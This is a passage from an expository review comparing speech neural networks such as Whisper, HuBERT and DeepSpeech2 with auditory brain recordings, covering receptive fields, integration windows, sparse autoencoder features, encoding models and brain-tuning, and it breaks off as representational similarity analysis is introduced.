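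The network behind a real neuron's response is unknown, so physiologists train an artificial one to imitate the response. In *Deep neural networks effectively model neural adaptation to changing background noise*, Mischler, Keshishian and colleagues (2022) did this for 193 electrodes in the brains of six epilepsy patients. The patients heard about 20 minutes of stories while the background switched every few seconds between silence and the noise of a bar, a city or a jet. A five-layer network given the last 650 milliseconds of sound predicted the recordings better than a linear STRF, with a median gain in correlation of 0.095. For three of the four backgrounds, the advantage was larger just after a switch. The network also predicted the recordings better than separate STRFs fitted to each background.

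The weights of the network's dynamic STRFs shrank when the new background increased the sound's contrast and grew when contrast fell (a correlation of −0.78). The STRFs also changed shape. After jet noise began, for example, the negative weights shifted towards the jet's frequencies, so the noise suppressed the predicted response.

Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, applied the method to single neurons. They recorded 685 of them in the superior temporal gyrus, a higher auditory area, while eight patients listened to sentences during brain surgery. Following the 2020 work, they measured three ways in which a receptive field departs from a fixed one:

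- **Gain change:** the pattern of weights stays the same but gets stronger or weaker.
- **Temporal hold:** the pattern slides to longer delays as time passes, so the weights stay on one event in the sound, such as the burst of a "k", after it is over.
- **Shape change:** the pattern itself changes, even after the researcher corrects for any sliding.

Most neurons strongly showed one or two of gain change, temporal hold and shape change, but not all three. Gain change and temporal hold tended to occur together, and in deeper layers of the cortex than shape change.

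A dynamic STRF describes a network trained to imitate a neuron, and two such networks can predict the neuron equally well with different weights. Leonard and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on different parts of the data and set a weight to zero unless it had the same sign in all ten. This problem doesn't arise for a speech model made of rectified linear units, because the researcher already has the network and doesn't need to train another to imitate it.

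Physiologists have also tried models that combine the outputs of several fixed filters nonlinearly. The toy change detector has this form. *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* links these models to the network approach and reports that they are easy to interpret but hard to fit accurately to natural sounds.

### Attention and normalisation

The derivation fails for Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM because they are transformers. At each moment, normalisation divides a layer's activity by a measure of its spread. Attention combines information from different moments, using weights that the network computes from the sound. Both operations multiply or divide one quantity that depends on the input by another, so the output isn't exactly a weighted sum, even for tiny changes in the sound.

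A researcher can still compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in the sound. Another method, common in circuit tracing for text models, is to record the attention weights and divisors for one sound, hold them fixed, and calculate the weights of the simpler network that remains. The two methods give the same answer in a network of rectified linear units, but they can differ completely in a transformer. For example, if all the activity entering a normalisation step doubles, the divisor doubles too and the output stays the same. The gradient therefore shows no effect of the activity's overall strength, and multiplying the gradient by the activity gives zero. With the divisor held fixed, the same multiplication gives the full output.

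The gradient predicts the effect of a small change, while the fixed version divides up the output the network produced. Neither reliably predicts the effect of a large change, such as replacing a falling pitch with a rising one. Predicting such effects requires a method that uses only a unit's responses to sound and assumes nothing about how the network produces them.

### How much sound a unit takes in

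A unit's integration window is the stretch of sound that can affect its response at a given moment. The network's design sets an upper limit, but the window may be much shorter in practice. To measure it, a researcher plays the same segment of sound in different surroundings:

1. Cut many segments of one length, say 100 milliseconds, from recordings of speech.
2. Join them in two different random orders, so that each segment has different neighbours in each.
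3. Record the unit's response to both sequences.
4. Arrange each set of responses as a table with one row per segment and one column per moment since the segment began.
5. For each moment, correlate the column from the first table with the same column from the second. This is the cross-context correlation.
6. Repeat with shorter and longer segments.

When a segment begins, the unit is still responding mostly to the neighbouring segments, which differ between the two sequences, so the correlation is close to zero. It rises as more of the window falls within the shared segment. If the whole window fits inside the segment, the unit gives the same response in both sequences and the correlation reaches 1. Brain recordings are noisy, so physiologists also play the same sequence twice and use the correlation between those two responses as the ceiling.

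*Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani, 2021) defines the window as the shortest segment for which the correlation peaks at 0.75. This threshold is a convention. A unit that averaged the last 400 milliseconds of a randomly varying sound would reach 0.75 with segments of 300 milliseconds, because three quarters of its input would be the same in both sequences.

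They measured windows in DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with two convolutional layers, five recurrent layers and an output layer. They used 6,184 segments at each of 23 lengths, from 20 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds. The recurrent layers run in both directions and could use the whole recording, yet nearly every unit had a limited window. The median rose from 58 milliseconds in the first layer to 592 milliseconds in the last recurrent layer. In an untrained copy, all the recurrent layers had medians between 167 and 204 milliseconds. Training had shortened the windows in the early layers and lengthened them in the late ones.

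### Clock time or speech rate

People speak at different speeds, so a window of 200 milliseconds may contain two speech sounds or five. A unit's window could cover a fixed amount of time or a fixed amount of speech. To test this, Keshishian and colleagues slowed the recordings down or sped them up by 20% without changing the pitch, and measured the windows again. They divided the proportional change in the window by the proportional change in the speech. A score of 0 means the window's duration stays the same, and 1 means it changes in proportion to the speech. For example, if slowing speech by 20% lengthens a 500-millisecond window to 584 milliseconds, the score is 0.168/0.2 = 0.84.

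That was the median score in the third recurrent layer for slowed speech. In the first recurrent layer it was 0.19, and in the untrained network it was close to 0 throughout. DeepSpeech2 had trained only on speech at natural speeds, so it must have learned to adapt from the ordinary variation between talkers and words. A fully convolutional network also developed longer windows in later layers, but they adapted less to the speed of speech.

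In the auditory cortex, by contrast, integration windows barely lengthen when speech slows down. Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues recorded from electrodes in patients who heard segments of a story at two speeds (*Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, 2024; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025). Every speech sound lasted three times as long in the slow version, but the windows were only about 5% longer, even in areas that specialise in speech.

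Each of those electrodes picks up thousands of neurons, so the average might have concealed some that adapt. Sabat, Gouyette and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*, therefore used much finer electrodes in ferrets. The windows ranged from about 15 to 150 milliseconds, with medians of 31 in primary auditory cortex and 54 outside it. Slowing and speeding up speech and ferret calls by a factor of two had no clear effect on the windows. The apparent adaptation of some cells was probably noise. When the team split the data in half, a cell's adaptation in one half hardly predicted its adaptation in the other (a correlation of 0.09), whereas its overall window was consistent (0.72).

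| | DeepSpeech2 | Human auditory cortex | Ferret auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical windows | 58 ms (first layer) to 592 ms (last recurrent layer) | About 50 to 400 ms | About 15 to 150 ms |
| Longer at later stages? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow speech rate? | Mostly, from the third recurrent layer | Hardly at all | No clear sign |

In 2021, Keshishian and colleagues noted that the network's growing windows resembled those of the auditory system. That resemblance still holds, but the later recordings show that it does not extend to speech rate. Sabat and colleagues suggest that the brain handles fast and slow talkers through whole populations of neurons with different fixed windows, and that areas beyond the auditory cortex may have more adaptable ones. Evenly slowed speech is also unnatural, since people who slow down stretch some sounds more than others. The brain might adapt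 more to real changes of pace.

Keshishian and colleagues did not test networks with attention. Whisper's encoder can use all 30 seconds of its input at every moment, but how much its units actually use is an open question. The method would work on Whisper if each segment stayed in the same place and only its neighbours changed. Whisper adds a code for position to its input, so a segment at second 4 in one sequence and second 20 in the other might otherwise get different responses because of its position alone.

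### Long windows and prosody

A consonant may last only 50 milliseconds, but prosody extends over much longer stretches. In "You're coming tomorrow", the pitch of the last word can rise for several hundred milliseconds, and a listener can judge whether that pitch is high only by comparing it with the rest of the 1.2-second sentence. Stress on "you're" likewise depends on how loud, long and high-pitched the other syllables are. A unit with a 60-millisecond window can respond to the pitch at one moment, but not to the shape of the whole contour.

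Many studies average a layer's activity over the recording before training a probe, which can hide the pitch contour. Suppose a unit's activity follows pitch, which rises from 180 to 200 to 220 hertz in a question and falls from 220 to 200 to 180 in a statement. The average is 200 in both, so the probe can't distinguish them, even though the unit's activity over time differs. A unit in a later layer, with a window that covers the whole rise, could respond specifically to rising pitch, and its average would differ between the recordings.

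A probe on activity averaged over time might first detect intonation in a late layer, even though earlier layers contain the same information spread over time. Averaging loses less information about a style that lasts the whole sentence, such as whispering. For intonation, a fairer test would give the probe the activity in order, or at least separate averages for the beginning, middle and end of the sentence.

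### More features than units

Even with the right window, a unit may be hard to describe because it responds to several unrelated things. Leonard and colleagues found some neurons in the superior temporal gyrus that responded to several kinds of speech feature, such as pitch and particular consonants, although most responded to only a few. Single units in transformers are often far more mixed.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the activity. For example, two units could represent three features:

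| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of a consonant | 1 | 0 |
| Laugh | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cough | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a laugh, a later layer can add −0.5 times the first unit's activity to 0.87 times the second's. This gives 1 for a laugh and −0.5 for either of the other sounds. If a laugh and a burst occur together, the laugh detector and a similar burst detector both give 0.5, a weaker but still positive response. If all three sounds occur at once, the activity adds up to zero and the information is lost, so the scheme works only if few features are present at any moment. An STRF for unit 1 would also blend all three sounds.

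A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the original features. It turns a layer's activity *x* into a longer list *f* and then rebuilds the activity from that list:

*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to make the rebuilt activity *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. The function σ sets all but the strongest entries of *f* to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and *x̂* is a sum of the few active ones.

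### Sparse features in Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE* trained SAEs on all 12 encoder layers of both Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and everyday sounds. Each SAE represented a layer's 768 units with 6,144 features, about 50 of them active at a time.

If the features are really in the model, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them again. The team counted a feature as found again if some feature in the second SAE was active at nearly the same times. They report that more than 50% passed, but their printed results for HuBERT show this only in the later layers. The rates work out to about 7% in layer 1, 29% in layer 4, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. Features from early layers, where much of the information about pitch and voice quality may lie, therefore need particular caution.

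At most 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features, or 3%, had a counterpart in the same layer of Whisper. Part of this mismatch must come from the method, since SAEs trained twice on the same layer also disagree. But that can't be the main reason in layer 10, where 70% of features matched between training runs and only 2% matched between models. The researchers suggest that the models' different training is responsible. We therefore can't infer much about how one model represents laughter from a laughter feature in another.

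To find such features, the team looked for individual features whose activity could separate recordings with a given label from all the others. Features for whispering appeared in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT. The one they singled out, in layer 4, was far from reliable, with an F1 score of 0.6 (the score accounts for missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They found features for laughter in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. They also found features for sighs and sneezes, but no reliable feature for breathing. Two features in layer 11 of HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech. Similarly, some of the neurons that Leonard and colleagues recorded responded only when a sentence began.

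Deleting a feature that detects laughter would probably leave much of the model's information about laughter in place, because information about one concept can be spread across many features. The team tested this kind of redundancy with recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. They removed features in order of how well each distinguished "A" from the other vowels, and checked which vowels a classifier could still recognise. "A" was almost gone after they had removed 1,152 features (19%), while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were gone. This gap shows that the SAE separates the vowels to some degree. Still, removing "A" took over a thousand features and removing accent took about 2,000, whereas removing a concept from a text model can take only tens.

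Steering provides the best evidence that the model uses any of these features. Whisper sometimes transcribes words when nobody is speaking. The team picked the 100 features that best predicted this error, shifted each in the direction opposite to the one that predicted it, and passed the rebuilt activity on to the rest of the model. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11% on average, while its word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Shifting the features three times as far nearly eliminated the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

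In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a refined version of this method on a larger set of non-speech recordings. The error rate fell from 73% to 14% in the small Whisper model and from 87% to 27% in the large one. Steering SAE features consistently worked better than steering the raw activity. These experiments show that Whisper uses the chosen features, taken together, to detect whether someone is speaking. They don't test whether it uses the features for laughter or whispering.

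*AudioSAE* also compared features with brain activity, using electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from electrodes on the scalps of 19 people listening to audiobooks. It fitted the same kind of weighted sum over delays as in an STRF, with a feature's activity in place of the spectrogram. Some features predicted the signal at one electrode, at delays of up to half a second. Many of these features responded mainly to particular vowels. Vowels are usually the loudest part of a syllable, and EEG follows the loudness of speech, so loudness alone may explain the link. A fair test would check whether the features predict anything that loudness does not.

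Features are also hard to name. The team had a captioning model describe the sounds that activated each feature, and a language model summarise the captions. For a feature that responded to the syllable "ba", the summary was "a man is speaking", which leaves out the syllable.

Their other method for naming features was to take the recordings that activated a feature most strongly, cut out one second of spectrogram around each active moment, and average the pieces. This is the response-triggered average that physiologists have long used on neurons, so with speech it will also show sounds that merely tend to accompany the one that drives the feature. The correction physiologists apply to STRFs would work here too. Measuring a feature's integration window would also show how much of that second could affect its response.

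## What does it show when a model's activity predicts brain activity?

An encoding model predicts brain activity using the same regression as a spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), but its input is a speech model's activity instead of a spectrogram. Researchers who say that speech networks resemble human hearing most often cite high scores from encoding models as evidence.

### Fitting an encoding model

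The procedure has seven steps:

1. Play speech to people and record their brain activity. Electrodes on the brain's surface, which surgeons place for medical reasons, follow the activity many times a second. Functional MRI (fMRI) covers the whole brain in small cubes called voxels, but it measures blood oxygen, which takes several seconds to respond.
2. Play the same speech to the network and save the activity of one layer.
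3. Bring the two recordings to the same rate and add delayed copies of the layer's activity, because the brain responds after the sound. The delays run to about 0.4 seconds for electrodes and 10 seconds for fMRI.
4. Fit a ridge regression for each electrode or voxel on most of the recordings, say 80%.
5. Use the fitted weights to predict the response to speech left out of the fit. The score is the correlation *r* between prediction and recording, or *R*², the share of the response's variance that the prediction accounts for.
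6. Divide the score by the noise ceiling, the best score possible given how variable the recordings are.
7. Repeat with the other layers and with simpler features, such as a spectrogram.

The prediction is a weighted sum over units and delays. With 768 units and 20 delays, each electrode has 15,360 weights.

To find the noise ceiling, researchers play some sounds several times and check how well the brain's responses agree. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, used three scans of each person. If the responses in any two scans have a correlation of 0.5, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of all three at 3 × 0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Noise also affects the weights, since the regression learns them from noisy recordings, so the prediction has a reliability of its own. The corrected score is

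corrected *r*² = *r*² / (reliability of the response × reliability of the prediction)

If the raw *r*² is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.80, the noise-corrected *r*² is 0.30/(0.75 × 0.80) = 0.50, so the network predicts half of the variance that any model could predict.

### What the network adds

A network's activity contains a lot of information about loudness and frequency, but so does a spectrogram. Variance partitioning measures how much of the prediction depends on the network. The researcher fits three regressions, one on acoustic features, one on the network layer and one on both. If *R*² is 0.10 for the acoustic features, 0.15 for the layer and 0.17 for both, adding the layer to the acoustic features explains a further 7% of the variance in brain activity.

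| Part of the prediction | Calculation | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network layer provides it | 0.17 − 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Only the acoustic features provide it | 0.17 − 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Either one provides it | 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.17 | 0.08 |

The acoustic features can therefore account for 0.08 of the network's 0.15, or 53%. This share depends on which acoustic features the researcher includes. If an electrode's signal follows pitch but the features describe only loudness, the analysis attributes everything the network predicts through pitch to the network alone.

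### The first comparisons

*A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior* (Kell, Yamins and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early study. Kell and colleagues trained a network to recognise 587 words and 41 musical genres in background noise, then used it to predict fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds, each two seconds long. The trained network predicted 69.9% of the variance in the typical voxel after correction for noise. A bank of fixed filters, each tuned to a particular pattern in frequency and time, predicted 55.1%. The same network with random weights predicted less than the filters did.

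Intermediate layers best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. This order remained when Kell and colleagues used only the 113 sounds that weren't speech or music, which suggests that it didn't merely reflect the surrounding areas' known preference for speech and music.

Five years later, *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* (Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to larger speech models and faster recordings. The team recorded from 553 electrodes in nine English-speaking patients, who listened to 599 sentences (499 according to the methods section). They compared five networks: HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 with and without extra training in transcription, a network of the same design trained only to transcribe, and DeepSpeech2.

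They scored each network against a strong baseline of 208 features describing the spectrogram, the loudness contour, the pitch and the speech sounds. The table shows the gains for HuBERT, the best network overall.

| Stage of hearing | Responses | Best HuBERT layer | Gain in *R*² over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | 50 simulated neurons | Transformer layer 1 | 39.9% |
| Midbrain | 100 simulated neurons | Transformer layer 1 | 76.3% |
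| Primary auditory cortex | 53 electrodes | Transformer layer 1 | 3.4% (not significant) |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 144 electrodes | Transformer layer 10 | 23.0% |

The two largest gains are the weakest evidence about people, because the nerve and midbrain responses came from a computer model, not from recordings. These gains show that HuBERT can predict that model's output. The output includes nonlinear effects, such as responses that level off in loud sound, which a weighted sum of baseline features can't reproduce. In primary auditory cortex, where responses were recorded, HuBERT gave no reliable improvement. The gain in the superior temporal gyrus, a higher auditory area, is solid evidence. All the gains are ratios, so they don't show how close the predictions come to the noise ceiling. A gain of 23% would raise an *R*² of 0.20 to about 0.25.

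Li and colleagues also trained one HuBERT on English and another on Mandarin. In native English speakers, the English network predicted responses to English better than responses to Mandarin, and the gap roughly doubled between the network's early and late layers. The Mandarin network showed the opposite pattern in native Mandarin speakers. A spectrogram predicted responses to the two languages about equally well, so the difference must come from something the networks learned. But each network was compared only with native speakers of the language it was trained on. A network trained on English may represent English in more detail, and so predict responses to English better in any listener. Testing the English network on Mandarin speakers would show whether the listener's native language matters.

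### Networks that predict the brain badly

Tuckute and colleagues asked how general such results are. They tested nine publicly available audio networks and ten that they trained themselves against fMRI recordings from 28 people who heard the 165 sounds used in the 2018 study. Fifteen of the 19 networks did better than the fixed filters, and most predicted between 60% and 75% of the explainable variance. The other four, all publicly available, did worse than the filters, although they performed well at the tasks they were built for.

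The three speech recognisers, including versions of wav2vec 2.0 and DeepSpeech2, predicted brain activity less well than all the main networks that Tuckute and colleagues had trained themselves. But Li and colleagues got good predictions from the same two families of model. The test sounds probably explain much of the difference, because Li's patients heard only sentences, whereas most of the 165 sounds in Tuckute's study were neither speech nor music. The recognisers' training on clean audiobook recordings may also have contributed. When Tuckute and colleagues retrained their own networks on speech without background noise, the scores fell in every comparison.

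To isolate the effect of the training task, the team trained networks of the same design on the same sounds and changed only the labels. One version had to name the word, another the speaker and another the background sound. They then described the voxels' responses as mixtures of six patterns, three of which were selective for sounds with a clear pitch, for speech and for music. Networks trained on words or speakers generally predicted the speech pattern best. Networks trained on background sounds, which included many instruments and kinds of music, predicted the pitch and music patterns best. A network trained on all three tasks scored highest overall.

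The task a network is trained on affects which parts of the brain it can predict. Transcription is a narrow task, and in Li and colleagues' study, training an encoder further on it made the encoder's deep layers worse at predicting activity in higher auditory cortex.

### What the match consists of

These studies showed that many networks predict brain activity better than older models do. More recently, researchers have investigated which information in the networks is responsible for the better predictions.

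In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) used variance partitioning to investigate what it shows when activity in large versions of Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM predicts brain activity. They recorded from 1,268 electrodes in nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They compared the models with features describing the spectrogram, its modulations, whether anyone was speaking, the speech sounds, the grammar and the meaning of the words. To describe meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involved a personal value or belief.

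These readable features could account for more than 95% of what the earliest layers predicted and more than 75% of what the deepest layers predicted. The part that only the speech model predicted grew with layer depth and model size. It was largest in the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, which contributes to language. No one yet knows what this part consists of.

In a separate analysis, Shimizu and colleagues looked for meaning in the speech models. They identified the variance in brain activity that the meaning features predicted and the other readable features did not. In part of the inferior frontal gyrus, the speech models accounted for about 40% of this variance. The share rose with model size and with the amount of preceding speech the model received, up to five seconds for HuBERT and WavLM and 30 seconds for Whisper. Shimizu and colleagues found little meaning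 in the middle layers of a small Whisper model. They point out that an earlier study used these layers when it concluded that speech models lack the kind of meaning that matters for predicting brain activity.

To see how information about the sound changed across Whisper's layers, the team compared the model's predictions of brain activity with those of spectrograms covering different stretches of time. The overlap with a spectrogram of the last 50 milliseconds shrank steadily through the layers. The overlap with a spectrogram of the last half-second grew until about layer 16 in the superior temporal gyrus but shrank in primary auditory cortex. Later layers thus keep a less detailed record of a longer stretch of sound. This fits the lengthening integration windows in DeepSpeech2, although it measures how much of the past can be read from a layer, not how much affects each unit.

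Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They argue that a layer predicts the brain well when it represents abstract properties of language, such as meaning, that are not obvious from the surface of the signal. They measure this by the layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways its activity varies. For example, a bead on a coiled wire has a position in three-dimensional space but an intrinsic dimension of one, because it can only move along the wire.

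In text models, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to predict brain activity better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for electrode recordings. The correlations were much weaker in speech models, at 0.40 for fMRI and 0.29 for electrodes. They also varied between speech models. For fMRI, the correlation was 0.97 in Whisper but −0.14 in the smaller WavLM. Cheng and colleagues attribute the smaller WavLM's match with the brain to low-level similarity with auditory cortex.

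Shimizu's and Cheng's results are compatible. Simple features can account for most of the score in every layer, while abstraction accounts for much of the difference between one layer and the next. For speech models, the figures are more consistent with the simpler account. If all we know is that a Whisper layer predicts activity in auditory cortex, most of the match probably comes from the spectrogram and the speech sounds.

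### Whisper through time

*Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* used the same podcast recordings to test when each layer of a small Whisper model matches brain activity. For each of 5,137 words, it used the layers to predict brain activity between two seconds before the word began and two seconds after. Early layers gave the best predictions just before and around the start of a word, and middle layers gave the best predictions afterwards. The best-predicted sites also shifted forwards along the temporal lobe and into frontal areas.

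The predictions began to improve shortly before a word started. The paper suggests that listeners partly anticipate upcoming words. They may, but this result doesn't show it, because the regression received sound from before and after each predicted moment. Certain words and sounds tend to follow each other, so the brain's response to one word can be predicted from the next word. A better test would give the model only sound that the listener had already heard, as Shimizu and colleagues did.

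### Training speech models on brain recordings

The studies above leave the speech model unchanged. Brain-tuning continues the model's training, with recorded brain activity as the target. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) brain-tuned wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories, and tuned a separate copy of each model for each person.

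Tuning raised the scores of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on a new story by about 30% in language areas. It did not improve Whisper's score there, or any model's score in primary auditory cortex. After tuning, the match between all three models and language areas depended less on low-level features such as the spectrum and sequences of speech sounds. In the late layers before tuning, a word like "divine" was closer to "divide", which sounds similar, than to "god", which is related in meaning. Tuning shifted this balance towards meaning.

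The tuned models were also better at recognising words and speech sounds and at several tasks that require some understanding of a sentence. Tuning on fMRI recordings shuffled in blocks, so that they no longer matched the stories, produced no such gains. The improvement therefore depended on the link between the sound and the brain's response to it, not just on extra training.

Emotion recognition improved slightly in one model and got slightly worse in the other two. Moussa and colleagues chose this task as the least dependent on meaning, because tone of voice predicts emotion well. The brain recordings the models were trained to predict probably explain part of the result. They contained many more voxels from language areas than from auditory cortex, so training mainly rewarded the models for predicting areas that process meaning. The listeners also heard stories told for their content,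 without any controlled variation in delivery. So the experiment doesn't show that brain recordings are useless for teaching a model about tone of voice.

Cheng and colleagues tuned the ninth layer of the smaller WavLM in a similar way. The layer's intrinsic dimension rose along with its brain-prediction score, and the meaning of words became easier to decode from its activity. This is stronger evidence for their account than a correlation across layers, because they changed the layer's match with the brain and its abstraction changed too.

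Most brain-tuning had used one listener at a time, which risks teaching the model that person's peculiarities. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained each model on three people's responses to the same stories, one after another, and allowed less than 1% of its parameters to change. Predicting a new listener's brain responses with the tuned models then took a fifth as much fMRI data, and prediction scores rose by up to 50%.

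### Other ways to get a high score

A model can predict brain activity well without being brain-like, partly because properties of speech often change together. Suppose an electrode responds only to pitch and a model unit responds only to loudness. Speakers tend to get louder as their pitch rises. If pitch and loudness have a correlation of 0.7 in the recordings, the unit will predict 49% of the variance in the electrode's response without carrying any information specific to pitch. The same doubt arose about *AudioSAE*'s features and EEG.

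Testing on held-out speech does not rule out predictions that rely on the correlation between pitch and loudness, because held-out speech has that correlation too. Including the suspected feature in the baseline helps to rule them out. Li and colleagues' baseline included both pitch and loudness, and HuBERT's gain over it rem ​ains in the superior temporal gyrus but not in primary auditory cortex. Tuckute and colleagues checked for a simpler problem, in which a network predicts brain activity only by separating speech from other sounds. Their best network also predicted 51.9% of the variance in the speech-selective pattern among speech sounds alone.

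The regression has a lot of freedom. In the fMRI studies, it was fit to 83 sounds, and most layers had more than 83 units. Testing on new sounds reveals overfitting but, as with probes, doesn't show whether training the network mattered. Kell and colleagues' untrained network, with random weights, still predicted a substantial share of the variance.

A trained network should be compared with the same network after its learned structure has been destroyed. Tuckute and colleagues did this by shuffling the weights within each layer of all their networks. Every shuffled network predicted brain activity less well than its trained version, and none did better than the fixed filters. The correspondence between deeper layers and higher auditory areas also disappeared. The best-supported findings in this literature are that training and depth both matter.

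Cheng and colleagues ran a different control, using random features of increasing dimension to predict brain activity. The correlation between predicted and measured activity levelled off at about 0.04, while trained models with a lower dimension exceeded 0.1, so high dimension alone isn't enough to match trained models. But this is a weak control for speech models, because the random features were built from an arbitrary list of numbers for each word and contained no information about how the word sounded.

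A more flexible mapping from model activity to brain activity makes it harder to tell how much of the prediction's accuracy comes from the model. *Mapping Whisper Representations* replaced the linear regression with a small recurrent network that could learn how to combine Whisper's activity over time. In one region next to primary auditory cortex, with four electrodes, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.31. Both methods used the same Whisper layer, so the improvement came from the mapping. The paper's comparison models were all linear, so it doesn't show how well the recurrent network would have done with a plain spectrogram.

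Slow drift can also inflate a score. Brain recordings change gradually as a patient tires or an electrode's contact shifts, and a story changes gradually too, as one speaker takes over from another. If a researcher takes four samples a second and picks test samples at random, nearly every test sample will have a training sample a quarter of a second away. The regression can then score well by interpolating between neighbouring samples. The problem is worse when samples overlap. The podcast has a new word about every 0.35 seconds, so the four-second windows for consecutive words share roughly 90% of their recording.

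Both studies of the podcast therefore held out long, continuous stretches. This removes most of the advantage, although *Mapping Whisper Representations* acknowledges that some may remain. That paper also tested significance by shuffling which word went with which brain response, but shuffling destroys slow drift along with the real match, so a significant result could come from either. Shifting the whole brain recording by several minutes would be a better check, because the drift would stay intact and any remaining score could not come from the brain's response to the words. The studies of 165 separate sounds are much less vulnerable to drift, since each data point is the average response to one sound over three scans.

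### What the score says about the model

Researchers designed encoding models to study the brain, and they can use the network purely as a tool for doing so. If a layer of HuBERT predicts activity in a brain area that pitch, loudness and speech sounds don't fully explain, then that area responds to something besides those features. This holds even if HuBERT works nothing like a brain.

A good score supports a narrower conclusion about the network, which is that some weighted combination of a layer's units rises and falls with a brain response, at least for the sounds in the experiment. The regression gives little weight to units that don't help predict the response. If 20 of a layer's 1,280 units follow the loudness of speech, the layer can predict an electrode's signal that follows loudness, whatever the other 1,260 units do. A layer could therefore score highly even if most of its units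 represent things that no brain represents. Tuckute and colleagues note that networks often rely on features that people ignore, and that encoding models can hide this.

Like a probe's accuracy, a score for how well a model's activity predicts brain activity doesn't show whether the model uses the information that makes the prediction possible. Shimizu and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and suggest removing or steering parts of the model to see how the prediction changes. That would show which parts carry the shared information, but not whether the model's transcripts or answers depend on them.

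For questions about one kind of information, predicting each of the model's units from known features is more useful than predicting brain activity from the model. Li and colleagues did this for HuBERT. The spectrogram alone accounted for 20% of the variance in the last convolutional layer, but for less than 3% by the fourth transformer layer, where speech sounds accounted for more. Pitch accounted for a fairly even share throughout. HuBERT's deep layers therefore still carry information about pitch, which a later stage could use to judge tone of voice.

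None of these studies reports a separate brain-prediction score for prosody or emotion. Tuckute and colleagues' pitch-selective pattern comes closest, but it applies to any sound with a clear pitch, including music, not specifically to how a speaker says something. Shimizu and colleagues had no separate features for pitch or emotion, so any match that depends on tone of voice could be part of the share they assign to the spectrogram or the share that only the speech models explain.

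Researchers could score intonation separately with matched-content contrasts, which compare sentences that have the same words but different intonation. Listeners would hear many sentences, such as "You're coming tomorrow", both as a statement and as a question. The researcher would subtract the brain's response to each statement from its response to the matching question, which would cancel most of what depends on the words alone. The encoding model would then predict the remaining difference from the corresponding difference in the network's activity. Including pitch and loudness among the comparison features would show whether the network predicts anything about the intonation that a simple pitch track does not.

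## Do models and brains find the same sounds alike?

An encoding model uses a regression that can give large weights to a few helpful units and little or none to the rest. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without fitting any weights. It tests whether the same pairs of sounds produce similar responses in both. For example, if the brain responds similarly to a laugh and a cough but differently to a vowel, a model that matches the brain should too.

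### From sounds to tables

RSA has five steps:

1. Play the same set of sounds to both systems.
2. Write each system's response to each sound as a list of numbers, one per unit, electrode or voxel.
3. Within each system, measure the distance between the responses to every pair of sounds. Common choices are the straight-line distance and one minus the correlation.
4. Put the distances in a table with one row and one column per sound.
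5. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair once. Most studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances.

Both tables have one row per sound, so they match in size even if one system has 1,280 units and the other has 57 voxels. Researchers can therefore compare them without working out which unit corresponds to which voxel. The same approach works across species. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early comparison of fMRI recordings from people with recordings of single neurons in monkeys. A table can also come from listeners' judgements or from a known property of the sounds, such as who is speaking. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the distances in all these tables reflect which differences between sounds are large in a system's representation and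 which are small.

### Four recordings

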